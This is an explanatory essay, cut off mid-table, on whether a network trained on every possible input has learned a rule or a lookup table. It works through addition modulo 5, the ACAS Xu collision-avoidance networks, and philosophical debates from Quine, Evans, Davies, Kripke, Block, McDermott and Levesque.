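# Whether a neural network trained on every possible input has learned the intended rule or a lookup table

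## What complete coverage means and which questions it leaves open

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the output for each input. Developers seldom set the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with its correct output, called the label, and an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to the label. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and people use the network on their own inputs.

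Most of those inputs are new, so a good score on the training examples is weak evidence that the network will handle them. Earlier experiments, described in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Chaibub Neto, 2018), showed that networks can fit even pure noise. Developers therefore use a held-out test, which tries the network on inputs kept out of training. Getting such inputs right is called generalisation.

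Some tasks have so few possible inputs that a network can be trained on all of them. A network's input space is the set of all inputs it can receive in the task as defined, and complete coverage means training on every input in that set. This leaves no inputs for a held-out test. Even if the network scores 100% on everything it will ever receive, it is unclear how much that score establishes.

### Twenty-five sums

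Addition modulo 5 is addition on a clock face with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, where 0 comes round again after 4. So 1 + 2 is 3, as usual, but 3 + 4 is 2. With five choices for each number there are 25 input pairs. The full list of pairs with the output for each is the input-output table, and part of it looks like this:

| Input pair | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 0 |
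| (2, 4) | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 3 |

Two small networks, both easy to build by hand, reproduce the whole table. Each has ten input units, five for the first number and five for the second, and every pair switches on one unit in each group of five.

The storing network has 25 middle units, one for each pair. A middle unit adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0, so it gives 1 when both its numbers are present and 0 otherwise. The weight of its connection to the output is the answer for its pair, such as 3 for (1, 2) and 2 for (3, 4). Only one middle unit is active for any input, so the network outputs that unit's weight. This is a lookup table, which stores and retrieves each answer separately, so that no answer helps to produce another.

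The adding network uses the same few weights for every pair and has no unit dedicated to any particular one. Its input weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its first step produces the ordinary sum *s*, which is between 0 and 8. Two more units compute max(0, *s* − 4) and max(0, *s* − 5). The first minus the second is 0 when *s* is 4 or less and 1 when *s* is 5 or more, and the output is *s* minus five times that difference.

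The two networks give the same output for each of the 25 pairs, so they compute the same function, and no score on those pairs can distinguish them.

A held-out test might have distinguished the rule from a lookup table. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that in tasks of this kind, the test set is the missing part of a finite table. Zhao's example is addition modulo 5 with three known pairs, (1, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 4). A lookup table of those three pairs has no coherent answer for (2, 4), while the rule gives 1. Under complete coverage, (2, 4) is also in the training data, and the network that stores its answers has a unit for it.

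Some researchers train networks on every possible input. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, mostly trained theirs on what they call the complete dataset, all 529 pairs for addition modulo 23, with no test set. They did this to make training steadier and the networks easier to interpret. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports a similar experiment on every pair modulo 20.

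A network has memorised an example if it gets it right only because that example was in the training set. This is a claim about what would have happened without the example, whereas "lookup table" describes a mechanism. Chaibub Neto instead defines memorisation as learning patterns unrelated to what the labels stand for, but also treats generalisation as a separate matter that concerns only unseen inputs. When there are no unseen inputs, generalisation in this sense doesn't apply. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the network memorised (2, 4); finding out would require leaving that pair out and training again.

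Four questions need separate answers. Was every possible input really on the list? Does the network answer each one correctly? Does it compute those answers using the intended rule? What will it do if the inputs or the network change? The intended rule is the procedure the designer wants carried out, and it also determines the correct outputs for inputs that nobody listed.

### Whether the list was complete

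An input here means everything that affects the output. If the adding program also feeds the network its own previous answer, and that answer can influence the next one, the input is a triple with 125 possibilities, and a list of 25 pairs leaves most of them out. A chatbot's input includes the earlier conversation, which alone makes the full list far too long to write down.

This issue arises in engineering with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its designers computed a table that scores each advisory for many possible encounters. The table was too big for certified aircraft computers, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to reproduce its 120 million entries (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*,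 2018).

Seven quantities define an encounter in that table. Five describe positions, headings and speeds, one is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the last is the advisory that the system gave a moment earlier, which is included to keep successive advisories consistent. A list of only the first five would omit part of the input, and the same encounter would appear in it with different labels and nothing to explain the difference.

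A second gap is that training on all 120 million entries covers the whole table but not the network's whole input space. The table covers a grid of values, and real sensor readings rarely fall exactly on grid points. The table-based system uses the nearest grid point, so it never needs values between them. The network accepts those in-between values and produces outputs for them. Rounding every reading to the grid before it reaches the network would close the gap, but would lose the smoothness that the network offers.

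### Whether each answer is right

A network can still get an input wrong after training on it. The algorithm reduces an error summed or averaged over many examples, and it may stop with some of them still wrong, or the network may be too small to fit them all. Julian and colleagues trained their network on the whole table 1,200 times over four days. At the end, its top-ranked advisory still differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million.

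They could give that figure because they ran the network on every entry. The advantage of complete coverage is that a computer can determine whether the network is right on the list by going through it. The check takes almost no time for 25 sums and is routine for tables of this size.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 smaller networks in a widely used ACAS Xu set with the tables, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables on about 92 to 99% of "clear of conflict" entries, but on only 57 to 70% of entries with a turn. An average over all entries would have hidden this difference, since the clear cases fill a large part of the table.

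Some of the disagreements may concern states on which the networks never trained, because the tables in this comparison hold nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories, while Julian and colleagues describe only 120 million states in total. The 2.02% is therefore stronger evidence that a network can train on an input and still get it wrong.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that reliable deductive reasoning requires exact learning, which means correctness on all inputs rather than good average performance. Some applications need only a bound on the worst error. *Learned Indexes for Dynamic Workloads* (2019) describes databases in which a trained model predicts a record's position in a sorted array. The engineers compare the predicted and true positions for every key and record the largest distance between them. Searching that far on either side of a prediction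 will find any record whose key they checked, regardless of how the model made the prediction.

The same goes for anyone who only ever submits the 25 pairs. If the list is complete, the check found every answer correct, and nobody changes the weights, the storing network works as well for that person as the adding network does. They need no more evidence, because the difference between the two networks cannot affect them.

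### How the network computes, and what happens when something changes

Most users cannot be sure that all their inputs will be on the list. The mechanism matters to them because it affects the network's answers in cases no one has checked, and the score on the list does not show what the mechanism is. In an older version of this problem, philosophers ask what makes it true that a person follows one rule and not another that fits all the same answers.

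A network trained on every possible input does not necessarily learn a lookup table. He and colleagues examined their network for addition modulo 23 and found that the weights of each middle unit followed a cosine wave of a single frequency. This regular structure is shared across input pairs, whereas a lookup table would hold a separate entry for each of the 529 pairs. They learned this from the weights, because a lookup table would have had the same accuracy.

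A careless measurement can also make a table look like a rule. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a deliberately built lookup table for addition modulo 113, which stores 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs and outputs zeros for the rest, so its outputs for the missing pairs don't distinguish between possible answers. Yet averaging its outputs over all pairs with the same sum gave a score of 100%, because grouping the pairs by sum already does the addition.

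If the task is extended to include the pair (4, 7), for which the intended rule gives 1, both networks need a new input unit for the number 7. The storing network has no middle unit for the pair, so it outputs 0. The adding network's sum depends on the weight of the new connection and is meaningless if training never adjusted that weight.

This second failure occurs in trained networks. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) tests networks on a rule about whether the two letters of a word are the same, using letters absent from training. The networks did poorly when each letter had its own input unit. The paper gives Marcus's explanation that the units for the new letters had never been active, so their weights were still at their random starting values.

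The adding network would still give a wrong answer if its new connection had the right weight, 7. It would compute a sum of 11, subtract 5 once, and output 6 instead of 1. The network uses one procedure for all 25 pairs, "subtract 5 if the sum has reached 5", which is correct for every pair but differs from addition modulo 5 once a sum reaches 10. Whether that procedure ever counted as the intended rule depends on what the designer had in mind for larger numbers. Showing that a network is not a lookup table therefore does not settle what it will do outside the list. Bengio and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution failure" for breakdowns on kinds of input that training did not include, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system learns a goal that fits its training data and carries it over wrongly to new data.

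The two networks also respond differently when a weight is removed. Removing the storing network's weight for the answer to (1, 2) makes only that answer wrong. If the adding network loses the weight that subtracts 5, it gets ten answers wrong, one for every pair whose ordinary sum is 5 or more.

Julian and colleagues tried to make their network faster by deleting connections 2% at a time and retraining after each round. Once 60% were gone, the share of wrong advisories had doubled, and the changes were scattered across the whole range of encounters. A check over the full list of inputs holds only for the weights that were tested, so someone has to run it again after any pruning or retraining.

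### When the labels are not what the designer meant

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose that the script that generated the table for addition modulo 5 mistakenly subtracts 5 only when the sum is greater than 5. The pairs (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) are then labeled 5 instead of 0. A network that reproduces the table perfectly gives four wrong answers, while a network that adds as the designer intended scores 21 out of 25. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem goal misspecification, meaning that the objective the developer specified is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. More training on the same labels cannot fix the problem, and running the network on the whole table will not reveal it.

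This difficulty arises in ACAS Xu, where Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into an exact logical form and tested them against ten operational requirements that earlier researchers had proposed. Four of the ten failed in at least one of the five tables. Researchers had previously verified several of these four on a small number of the networks, so in those cases a network that approximates a table met a requirement that the table itself breaks.

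A network can also depart from the table without making flying more dangerous. The network of Julian and colleagues gave a different advisory from the table 2.02% of the time, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters the probability of a near mid-air collision was lower with the network (1.272 in ten thousand) than with the table (1.546). They attribute the reduction to the way the network smooths between grid points. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the written requirements should count as the ground truth for the system. Until someone decides, "correct on every input" could mean either matching the table or meeting the requirements.

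## Philosophical arguments about fitting a rule and being guided by it

Philosophers of language argued about rival rules with identical results long before anyone trained a network on every possible input. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two Danish schools that teach English by different grammars. One grammar is old-fashioned and draws on Latin, the other is streamlined, and both allow exactly the same sentences. The boys from both schools end up speaking alike, so both grammars fit what every boy says, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.

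In Quine's terms, a rule fits behaviour whenever it describes the behaviour truly. A rule guides behaviour when it causes it, which Quine says can happen only if people know the rule and can state it. The law of falling bodies fits the motion of falling stones but doesn't guide it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, who keeps her balance without knowing any of the complicated equations that describe her movements.

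Neither of the two networks for addition modulo 5 is guided by a rule in Quine's sense, because neither can state one. But one stores 25 answers and the other adds. To distinguish them, we need a notion of guidance that requires more than fitting a rule but less than being able to state it. Quine distrusted this intermediate notion, which he found in the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers. They held that native speakers have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so two grammars can allow the same sentences while only one correctly describes the speakers' rules.

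Quine asked what evidence could show which of two grammars guides speakers when both fit what they say. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Linguists might ask native speakers which division is real, but they wouldn't understand their own question, because they don't yet know what would make a division real. Simplicity doesn't settle the question either. If every rival to the simplest grammar is hopelessly complicated, linguists will choose the simplest without needing a theory about speakers' minds. The claim that a grammar guides speakers has content only where two manageable grammars compete.

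Quine did not deny that there could be a fact about which grammar implicitly guides speakers, but he argued that claims of such guidance must connect with what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances. Their acceptance or rejection of sentences cannot be enough, since the rival grammars agree on which sentences are acceptable. He suggested looking at which transformations of a sentence, or which inferences, speakers will accept, and he allowed that this inquiry might convince him once the criteria were clearer.

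### The sceptic's case when the list is finished

Complete coverage lets a sceptic go further than Quine did. Suppose a network answers all 25 possible sums correctly. If it merely stored the answers instead of following the rule, something ought to be different. But the network's whole job is to produce those 25 outputs, and they would be the same either way. A linguist can always try another sentence, but here there are no more sums to try, so the sceptic concludes that there is no further question about whether the network follows the rule.

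Pointing to the weights doesn't answer this sceptic, who will reply that the same weights fit several descriptions. For all 25 pairs, the adding network's subtraction step gives the same result as dividing the sum by 5 and keeping the remainder. The sceptic can then ask why one description, rather than the other, should be the rule that the network follows.

Quine accepts the usual argument that speakers of a natural language must have rules of some kind, because English has infinitely many sentences and nobody could have learned each one separately. The sceptic's opponent cannot use this argument for a finite task, where every answer could in principle be stored separately. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up all its replies to argue that this is possible even for conversation.

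The sceptic is right for a person who will only ever submit those 25 pairs to an unchanging network. But the argument depends on the premise that the finished network's outputs are all anyone can observe. People can also watch a network while it learns, damage it, or change one of its answers and see what happens to the others. Two descriptions may well fit the adding network's weights equally, but "stores each answer separately" fits only the other network's weights.

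### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans used such observations in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He described a language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If the name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", the sentence *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

A theory of meaning for this language derives what each sentence means from axioms, which are basic statements. One theory has 100 axioms, one per sentence. Another has ten axioms for the names and ten for the predicates, and these combine to give the meaning of any sentence. Both theories yield the same 100 meanings, so a speaker who gets every sentence right fits both. The case is the same as that of the two networks and their 25 sums.

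Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms. Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use the belief in many ways, such as to protect a child or murder a rival. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it has a belief adds nothing to saying that it is disposed to avoid the food. Similarly, a speaker would use knowledge of an axiom about a name only to understand sentences that contain the name. Evans called this tacit knowledge and treated it as a set of dispositions. His account is therefore easier to apply to a network, which could meet it without believing or understanding anything.

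He defined the dispositions as follows. Take any predicate Φ, and suppose a speaker tacitly knows that Φ applies to exactly the things that are ψ. The speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if, on hearing Φ*a*, they will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is ψ. He defined tacit knowledge of what a predicate means in the same way, with the roles of name and predicate reversed.

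This does not yet exclude the speaker who has memorised 100 sentences, because that speaker also gives the right verdict on all ten sentences containing *a* and so has the disposition in a thin sense. Evans therefore also required that a single inner state help cause all ten judgements about *a*, and that another single state do the same for *F*. Someone who tacitly knows the shorter theory has 20 such states, two of which are involved in understanding any one sentence. The speaker with the list has 100 states, each responsible for one sentence.

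Wright reports two kinds of evidence that Evans thought would favour the 20 states. Speakers might come to understand new sentences after hearing their parts in other sentences. And speakers who stopped understanding one sentence, through illness or forgetting, might tend to lose the others that share a word with it. A speaker who lost the state for one name would lose ten sentences, and one who lost the states for a name and a predicate would lose 19, since one sentence contains both.

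Evans expected an account of the brain to settle the matter eventually. Wright disagreed because he thought the facts about how people learn and lose abilities would determine which account of the brain to accept. His point largely applies to networks too. Anyone with access to a network can read all its weights, but a list of weights does not show which ones together form one state. Finding out often requires changing some weights and observing how the network's answers change.

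### Davies's conditions

Wright also suspected that Evans's definitions were circular, because they explain knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names. He granted that this reflects something true about words, since people understand a name by being able to understand sentences in which they already know the other words. He also granted that the circularity is harmless if the aim is only to describe a set of related abilities. But he wanted a description of a disposition to specify independently what it is a disposition to do and when it will show.

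Martin Davies's account, in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), offers a way to avoid the circularity. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, describes the account as mentioning only whole sentences and the causes of judgements about them. If the axioms that give the meanings of some sentences are also enough to give the meaning of another sentence, then the states that cause the speaker's judgements about the first group must also be enough to cause the right judgement about that sentence. If this holds in every such case, the speaker tacitly knows the theory.

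In the theory with 20 axioms, the axioms that cover "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also cover "Harry is happy" and "John is sad". A speaker who tacitly knows that theory and understands the first pair therefore needs no further inner state to understand the second, even on first hearing it. In the theory with 100 axioms, each axiom covers only one sentence, so on this wording the theory meets the causal condition trivially for any speaker. To show that a speaker has only the list of 100 axioms, one has to show that the 20-axiom theory fails the condition.

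Davies then found a case that meets the condition but shouldn't. In it, a brain has 100 compartments, each storing the meaning of one sentence. The compartments happen to form a ten-by-ten grid in which sentences with the same name share a row and sentences with the same predicate share a column. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns, and a compartment without nutrients stops working. If the "Harry" row closes, the person can no longer understand any sentence about Harry. The open "Harry" row helps to cause the judgement about "Harry is sad", and the open "is happy" column helps to cause the judgement about "John is happy". Together they also keep "Harry is happy" working. The compartment for that sentence must still hold its entry, so the example assumes the stored contents. When a row or column closes, the person stops understanding exactly the sentences that share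 that name or predicate, even though the person has only a list of 100 sentences.

The storing network for addition modulo 5 is built much like this example. Its input unit for a first number of 3 feeds the middle units of all five pairs that begin with 3. If that input unit fails, none of the five middle units can switch on, and the network outputs 0 for each of these pairs. Four of the answers are then wrong, and the answer for (3, 2) is right only because 3 + 2 happens to equal 0 modulo 5. The same damage to the adding network makes all five answers wrong. Someone who saw only that these answers failed together could easily mistake the lookup table for a rule.

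*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, attributes to Davies the diagnosis that the nutrient channels work the same way whatever information the compartments contain. He therefore added the condition that if a speaker changes a judgement about one sentence, the states connecting it to related sentences must cause corresponding changes in the judgements about those sentences. A speaker with 20 states who comes to think that "Harry" names someone else will reinterpret all ten sentences about Harry. In the brain with 100 compartments, changing one entry leaves the other 99 as they were, however the nutrients flow.

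According to the post, revision also distinguishes two theories that both combine words. In one, a single extra axiom states how any name joins with any predicate. In the other, each of the ten predicate axioms contains its own instructions for joining the predicate to a name. Changing how names and predicates combine takes one revision in the first theory and ten in the second. A network could resemble the second theory by having a separate adding mechanism for each first number. It would be neither a lookup table for 25 pairs nor a single procedure for all of them.

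The post asks why someone could not invent another nutrient story to defeat the revision condition. This is easy, at least for the table of sums. Someone could attach a maintenance program to the storing network. Whenever a person raises the answer to one pair by 1, the program uses clock arithmetic to raise the other four answers in that row by 1 too. The answers are still stored separately, but a revision to one now spreads to the others. The program can do this only because it contains the row structure and the clock arithmetic, so the combined system contains part of the rule, although it doesn't use that part to answer sums. Whether the system passes the revision condition therefore depends on whether the program counts as part of it. This result is weaker than Davies wanted, but it still rules out a table with no such program attached.

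### Is a shared cause enough for a rule?

Wright's main objection would apply even if the conditions were perfect. He asks why evidence of shared causes should favour the theory with 20 axioms over the plain list combined with a claim about wiring, such as "one brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*". The second option explains the same learning and loss but adds nothing to the list's account of meaning. He also noticed that the shorter theory needs a 21st axiom, under which a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. Evans's account gives that axiom no state of its own, though the theory would be useless without it.

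*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that any theory is a theory of meaning if the requirements on it ensure that it delivers meanings. The post sides with neither position. It concludes that such dispositions are not a form of knowledge, because the speaker does not grasp the axioms and cannot give them as reasons.

This dispute is important for a theory of human understanding but has little bearing on the two networks. The adding network can be described as "a network that adds" or as "a list of 25 answers, produced by a mechanism whose weights are shared across pairs." The second description already distinguishes it from the storing network, and both descriptions lead to the same predictions about damage and revision.

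In his own proposal, Wright compares a theory of meaning to a program that would bring a homing pigeon back from an unfamiliar place. Researchers can first work out what information a device would need and how it would have to process it, and then look for a mechanism in the bird. Wright sees no reason why each item in the program should correspond to exactly one physical state. If he is right, a network may carry out a rule without having a separate unit for each step of the rule. The network that He and colleagues trained, with its shared cosine waves, may be an example. Wright admits that his proposal needs a clearer account of what it means for a system to embody information.

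### Plus and quus

Evans and Davies ask which procedure produces a known set of answers. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt about answers not yet given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presents the argument as Wittgenstein's work struck him, without endorsing it.

Suppose, as Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, puts it, that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now meets 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, called quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives its definition:

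*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. Both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. What fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus?

The natural reply is that the person is disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone has asked before. *Meaning and Rule-Following* lists the objection that dispositions also cover only a finite number of cases, while addition covers infinitely many. Some numbers are too long for anybody to read in a lifetime, so another function like quus can always differ from plus on those numbers.

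If a table lists the output for every possible input, exactly one function on those inputs fits it. Addition modulo 5 has 25 input pairs. If one pair is missing from the table, five functions with outputs from 0 to 4 fit the remaining entries, and if five pairs are missing, 3,125 functions fit. A fixed network with a finite input space also has finitely many dispositions to respond, and a computer can list them all. Nobody can list a person's dispositions for the whole of arithmetic.

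How much training on every input can settle depends on which inputs the network accepts. If it accepts numbers from 0 to 56, there are 3,249 possible input pairs, and plus and quus agree on every one. Training on all of them can't favour either function, because on this input space they are the same function. If the network accepts numbers up to 99, there are 10,000 pairs, and the two functions differ on 6,751 of them. Checking every pair will then tell them apart, but it won't rule out a variant of quus that first differs from plus at 100. The same question therefore arises again if someone later extends the network to three-digit numbers.

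A complete list of a network's answers also doesn't determine which of them are correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* treats the finite number of dispositions as a separate problem from systematic errors and from the fact that meaning something by a word settles how one ought to use it. If the larger network outputs 5 for 68 + 57, it might be adding badly or quadding well, and its outputs are the same under both descriptions. The obvious way to decide is to ask what the designer intended, and for a finite task the designer can answer by writing out the whole table. But if 68 + 57 was not on the designer's list, Kripke's sceptic can ask what made plus the intended rule. Adding the pair now, with the answer 125, settles what the network should do from then on but doesn't answer the sceptic's question about what the designer had meant before.

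### Learning, damage and revision as tests

The accounts of Evans and Davies suggest three ways to investigate which procedure a network uses. One is to see how much of the table a network needs to train on before it gets the rest right. Suppose the training data for addition modulo 5 contain only the nine pairs in which at least one number is 0. These are enough for a learner that already combines a contribution from each number by adding modulo 5. It learns a contribution of 2 from (2, 0) and 4 from (0, 4), then adds them to get 1 for (2, 4). It gets all 16 missing pairs right this way. A lookup table that stores the nine pairs and outputs 0 for everything else gets four of the 16 right, because their answers happen to be 0.

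But no sum among those nine pairs reaches 5, so ordinary addition fits them too. A learner that learns ordinary addition gets six of the 16 missing pairs right, barely more than the table, although it stores none of its answers separately. Success on missing pairs is good evidence against separate storage, but failure can result from applying the wrong rule to every pair. When training covers every pair, none are left to test, so this evidence has to come from another copy of the network, which may not work in the same way.

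Researchers can run damage tests on the very network in question. It is not enough to find that several answers fail together, as the brain with 100 compartments shows. The location of the damage matters, because a broken input unit disables a whole row in either network. It also matters which answers fail, because a network could save space by storing many unrelated answers on the same weights, and one cut would then spoil a scattered handful of them. Damage to a shared adding step would instead spoil the sums that need that step, such as the ten that reach 5 or more. If a network carries out its rule through many overlapping units, removing one may change no answers. Researchers need to predict which answers should fail before they damage the network.

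Suppose someone wants to revise the answer to (3, 1) from 4 to 0. In the storing network, they can change that one stored answer and leave the other 24 alone. In the adding network, they can raise the weight for a first number of 3 from 3 to 4, which moves the answers to all five pairs beginning with 3 up by one hour. They can instead raise the weight for a second number of 1, which moves the answers to the five pairs ending in 1. Both changes give the same new answer to (3, 1), so joint revision lets us predict that related answers will change, but not always which ones.

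People usually revise a trained network's answer by training the network further, and the training algorithm determines which weights change. The algorithm is a little like the maintenance program attached to the storing network, because when revising one answer changes others, some of that change may come from the algorithm. To find out how much, one can give the same retraining to a network known to store its answers separately and compare how the other answers change in the two networks.

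## Lookup tables and the argument from size

A network that stores 25 answers separately is easy to build, but nobody could build one that stores a reply to everything a person might say in an hour. Philosophers have imagined such a machine to argue that correct answers are not enough for intelligence. Some critics have replied that its table would not fit in the universe. Their reply suggests that we can learn something about a trained network, without examining its workings, by comparing its size with that of the corresponding lookup table.

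### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considers a stricter standard, under which a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including ones that no judge happens to make. He then describes a machine that meets this standard but, in his view, has no intelligence.

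English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which at least one party replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

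Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that a system can give sensible replies to everything and still lack intelligence, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it.

The idea is older than Block's paper. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports that John McCarthy mentioned such a table in passing in 1956. That year, Claude Shannon and McCarthy wrote that a definition of thinking must take into account how a machine arrives at its responses.

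One objection to Block is that, by his reasoning, the intelligence of any machine would belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents helped produce it. The table machine is more like a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We can't judge the player's own ability from those moves, however brilliant they are. Block also allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He claims only that at least one way of producing replies, looking them all up, is not intelligent.

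Block's machine is a vastly larger version of the network that stores the answers for addition modulo 5. Its list is complete and every reply on it is sensible, so no conversation of an hour or less can reveal that it is only looking up its replies. The labels for the 25 sums usually come from a short program that adds. A network that stores them repeats that program's results, much as Block's machine repeats what its programmers wrote.

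### Could the table be an intelligent program in another form?

McDermott disputes that such a table must lack intelligence. Suppose researchers have written an intelligent program that models Aunt Bertha. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored beliefs, updates those beliefs and waits for the next remark. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, sometimes speed up a loop by writing out several of its repetitions in a row. McDermott applies an extreme version of this technique to the program's loop.

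He first adds a separate branch to the program for every possible opening remark. Inside each branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can work out Aunt Bertha's reply in advance, and the branch only prints it. He then adds branches for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour runs out. The program is now a huge list of remarks and replies, equivalent to Block's table. Nobody had to think up the replies, and no step changed what the program would say. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence could have disappeared, so he holds that the table has whatever mental states the original program had, except possibly conscious experience, which he sets aside.

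The same procedure works on a program that adds modulo 5. The compiler does the addition in advance and writes a branch for each of the 25 pairs, such as one that prints 3 if the pair is (1, 2). Halfway through, the program looks up some answers and adds to get the others. There is no sharp boundary between the rule and the table, but they differ in how many answers would be spoiled by deleting the step that subtracts 5. At the start, the deletion would spoil ten answers. Each time the compiler writes a branch for one of those ten pairs, the deletion spoils one answer fewer, and by the end it spoils none. So the lack of a sharp boundary does not show that the final program still adds.

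It is harder to say whether intelligence survives the conversion, because the two philosophers start from different assumptions. McDermott assumes that a computer program could model a human mind, at least apart from conscious experience. His argument also requires every step that preserves the program's replies to preserve its mental states. Block's argument requires that two systems can give the same replies in every possible situation yet differ in intelligence. He supports this mainly with the judgement that the table machine is mindless, which he expects readers to share.

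They agree about a table that people wrote. McDermott imagines actors who record Aunt Bertha's replies to every possible next remark, then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. He argues that at every stage the judge is really talking to the actors, with a delay, so he disqualifies any table made this way, including the one Block described.

The disagreement is about a table that a compiler made. Block's chess example suggests that the table merely echoes the original program, while McDermott regards it as the same program in a different form. We don't need to resolve this for a trained network, because the question is whether the network stores each answer separately, and a table does so no matter what produced it.

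Neither table could exist in practice. McDermott limits each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and estimates that this allows about 10^367 possible remarks. For a conversation of 50 exchanges, he estimates that the table would have about 10^17,500 entries, though his figures multiply to 10^18,350. He also rules out shortcuts such as storing the judge's name once and inserting it into later replies. A program with enough such shortcuts is no longer a list of all conversations, and writing one that works would mean solving the ordinary problems of AI research.

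Block was aware of the difficulty, and McDermott quotes his suggestion that the machine might exist in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. That may be enough for a claim about what intelligence is, but it doesn't help explain what a network on an actual computer is doing. McDermott also mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a machine taking the Turing test should be limited to a reasonable size, so that it must compress the information it stores.

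### Twenty numbers in a room

In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Searle holds that the person would still know no Chinese after memorising the book. Levesque replies in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2009) that this depends on the book. Because it is hard to say what a book or program for conversation would have to contain, he considers addition instead.

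In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. The person first uses Book A, which has a chapter for every possible first number, a section in each chapter for every possible second number, and so on for all twenty. The entry for the twentieth number gives the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that someone who uses Book A is not adding, even if they have memorised it.

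There are 10^10 possibilities for each of the twenty numbers, so Book A needs 10^200 entries. Levesque says the universe has about 10^100 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. The usual estimate is about 10^80 atoms, which strengthens his point. A partial book would not help either. If it had 10^20 entries, about the most he thought a storage device could hold, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in it would be 1 in 10^180.

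Book B does the same job in a few pages. It has four procedures:

- PROC1 takes two digits and looks up their sum in a 10-by-10 table.
- PROC2 adds one digit to a three-digit running total. It uses PROC1 on each digit of the total in turn and carries where necessary.
- PROC3 goes down a column of digits and adds each one to the running total with PROC2.
- PROC4 takes the columns from right to left. It writes down the last digit of each column's total and carries the other two to the next column.

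The sum 58 + 67 + 49 is small enough to follow in full. The right-hand column contains 8, 7 and 9, and the left-hand column contains 5, 6 and 4.

| Column | Digit | Total before | Lookups in the 10-by-10 table | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 000 | 8 and 0: 08; 0 and 0: 00; 0 and 0: 00 | 008 |
| Right | 7 | 008 | 7 and 8: 15; 1 and 0: 01; 0 and 0: 00 | 015 |
| Right | 9 | 015 | 9 and 5: 14; 1 and 1: 02; 0 and 0: 00 | 024 |
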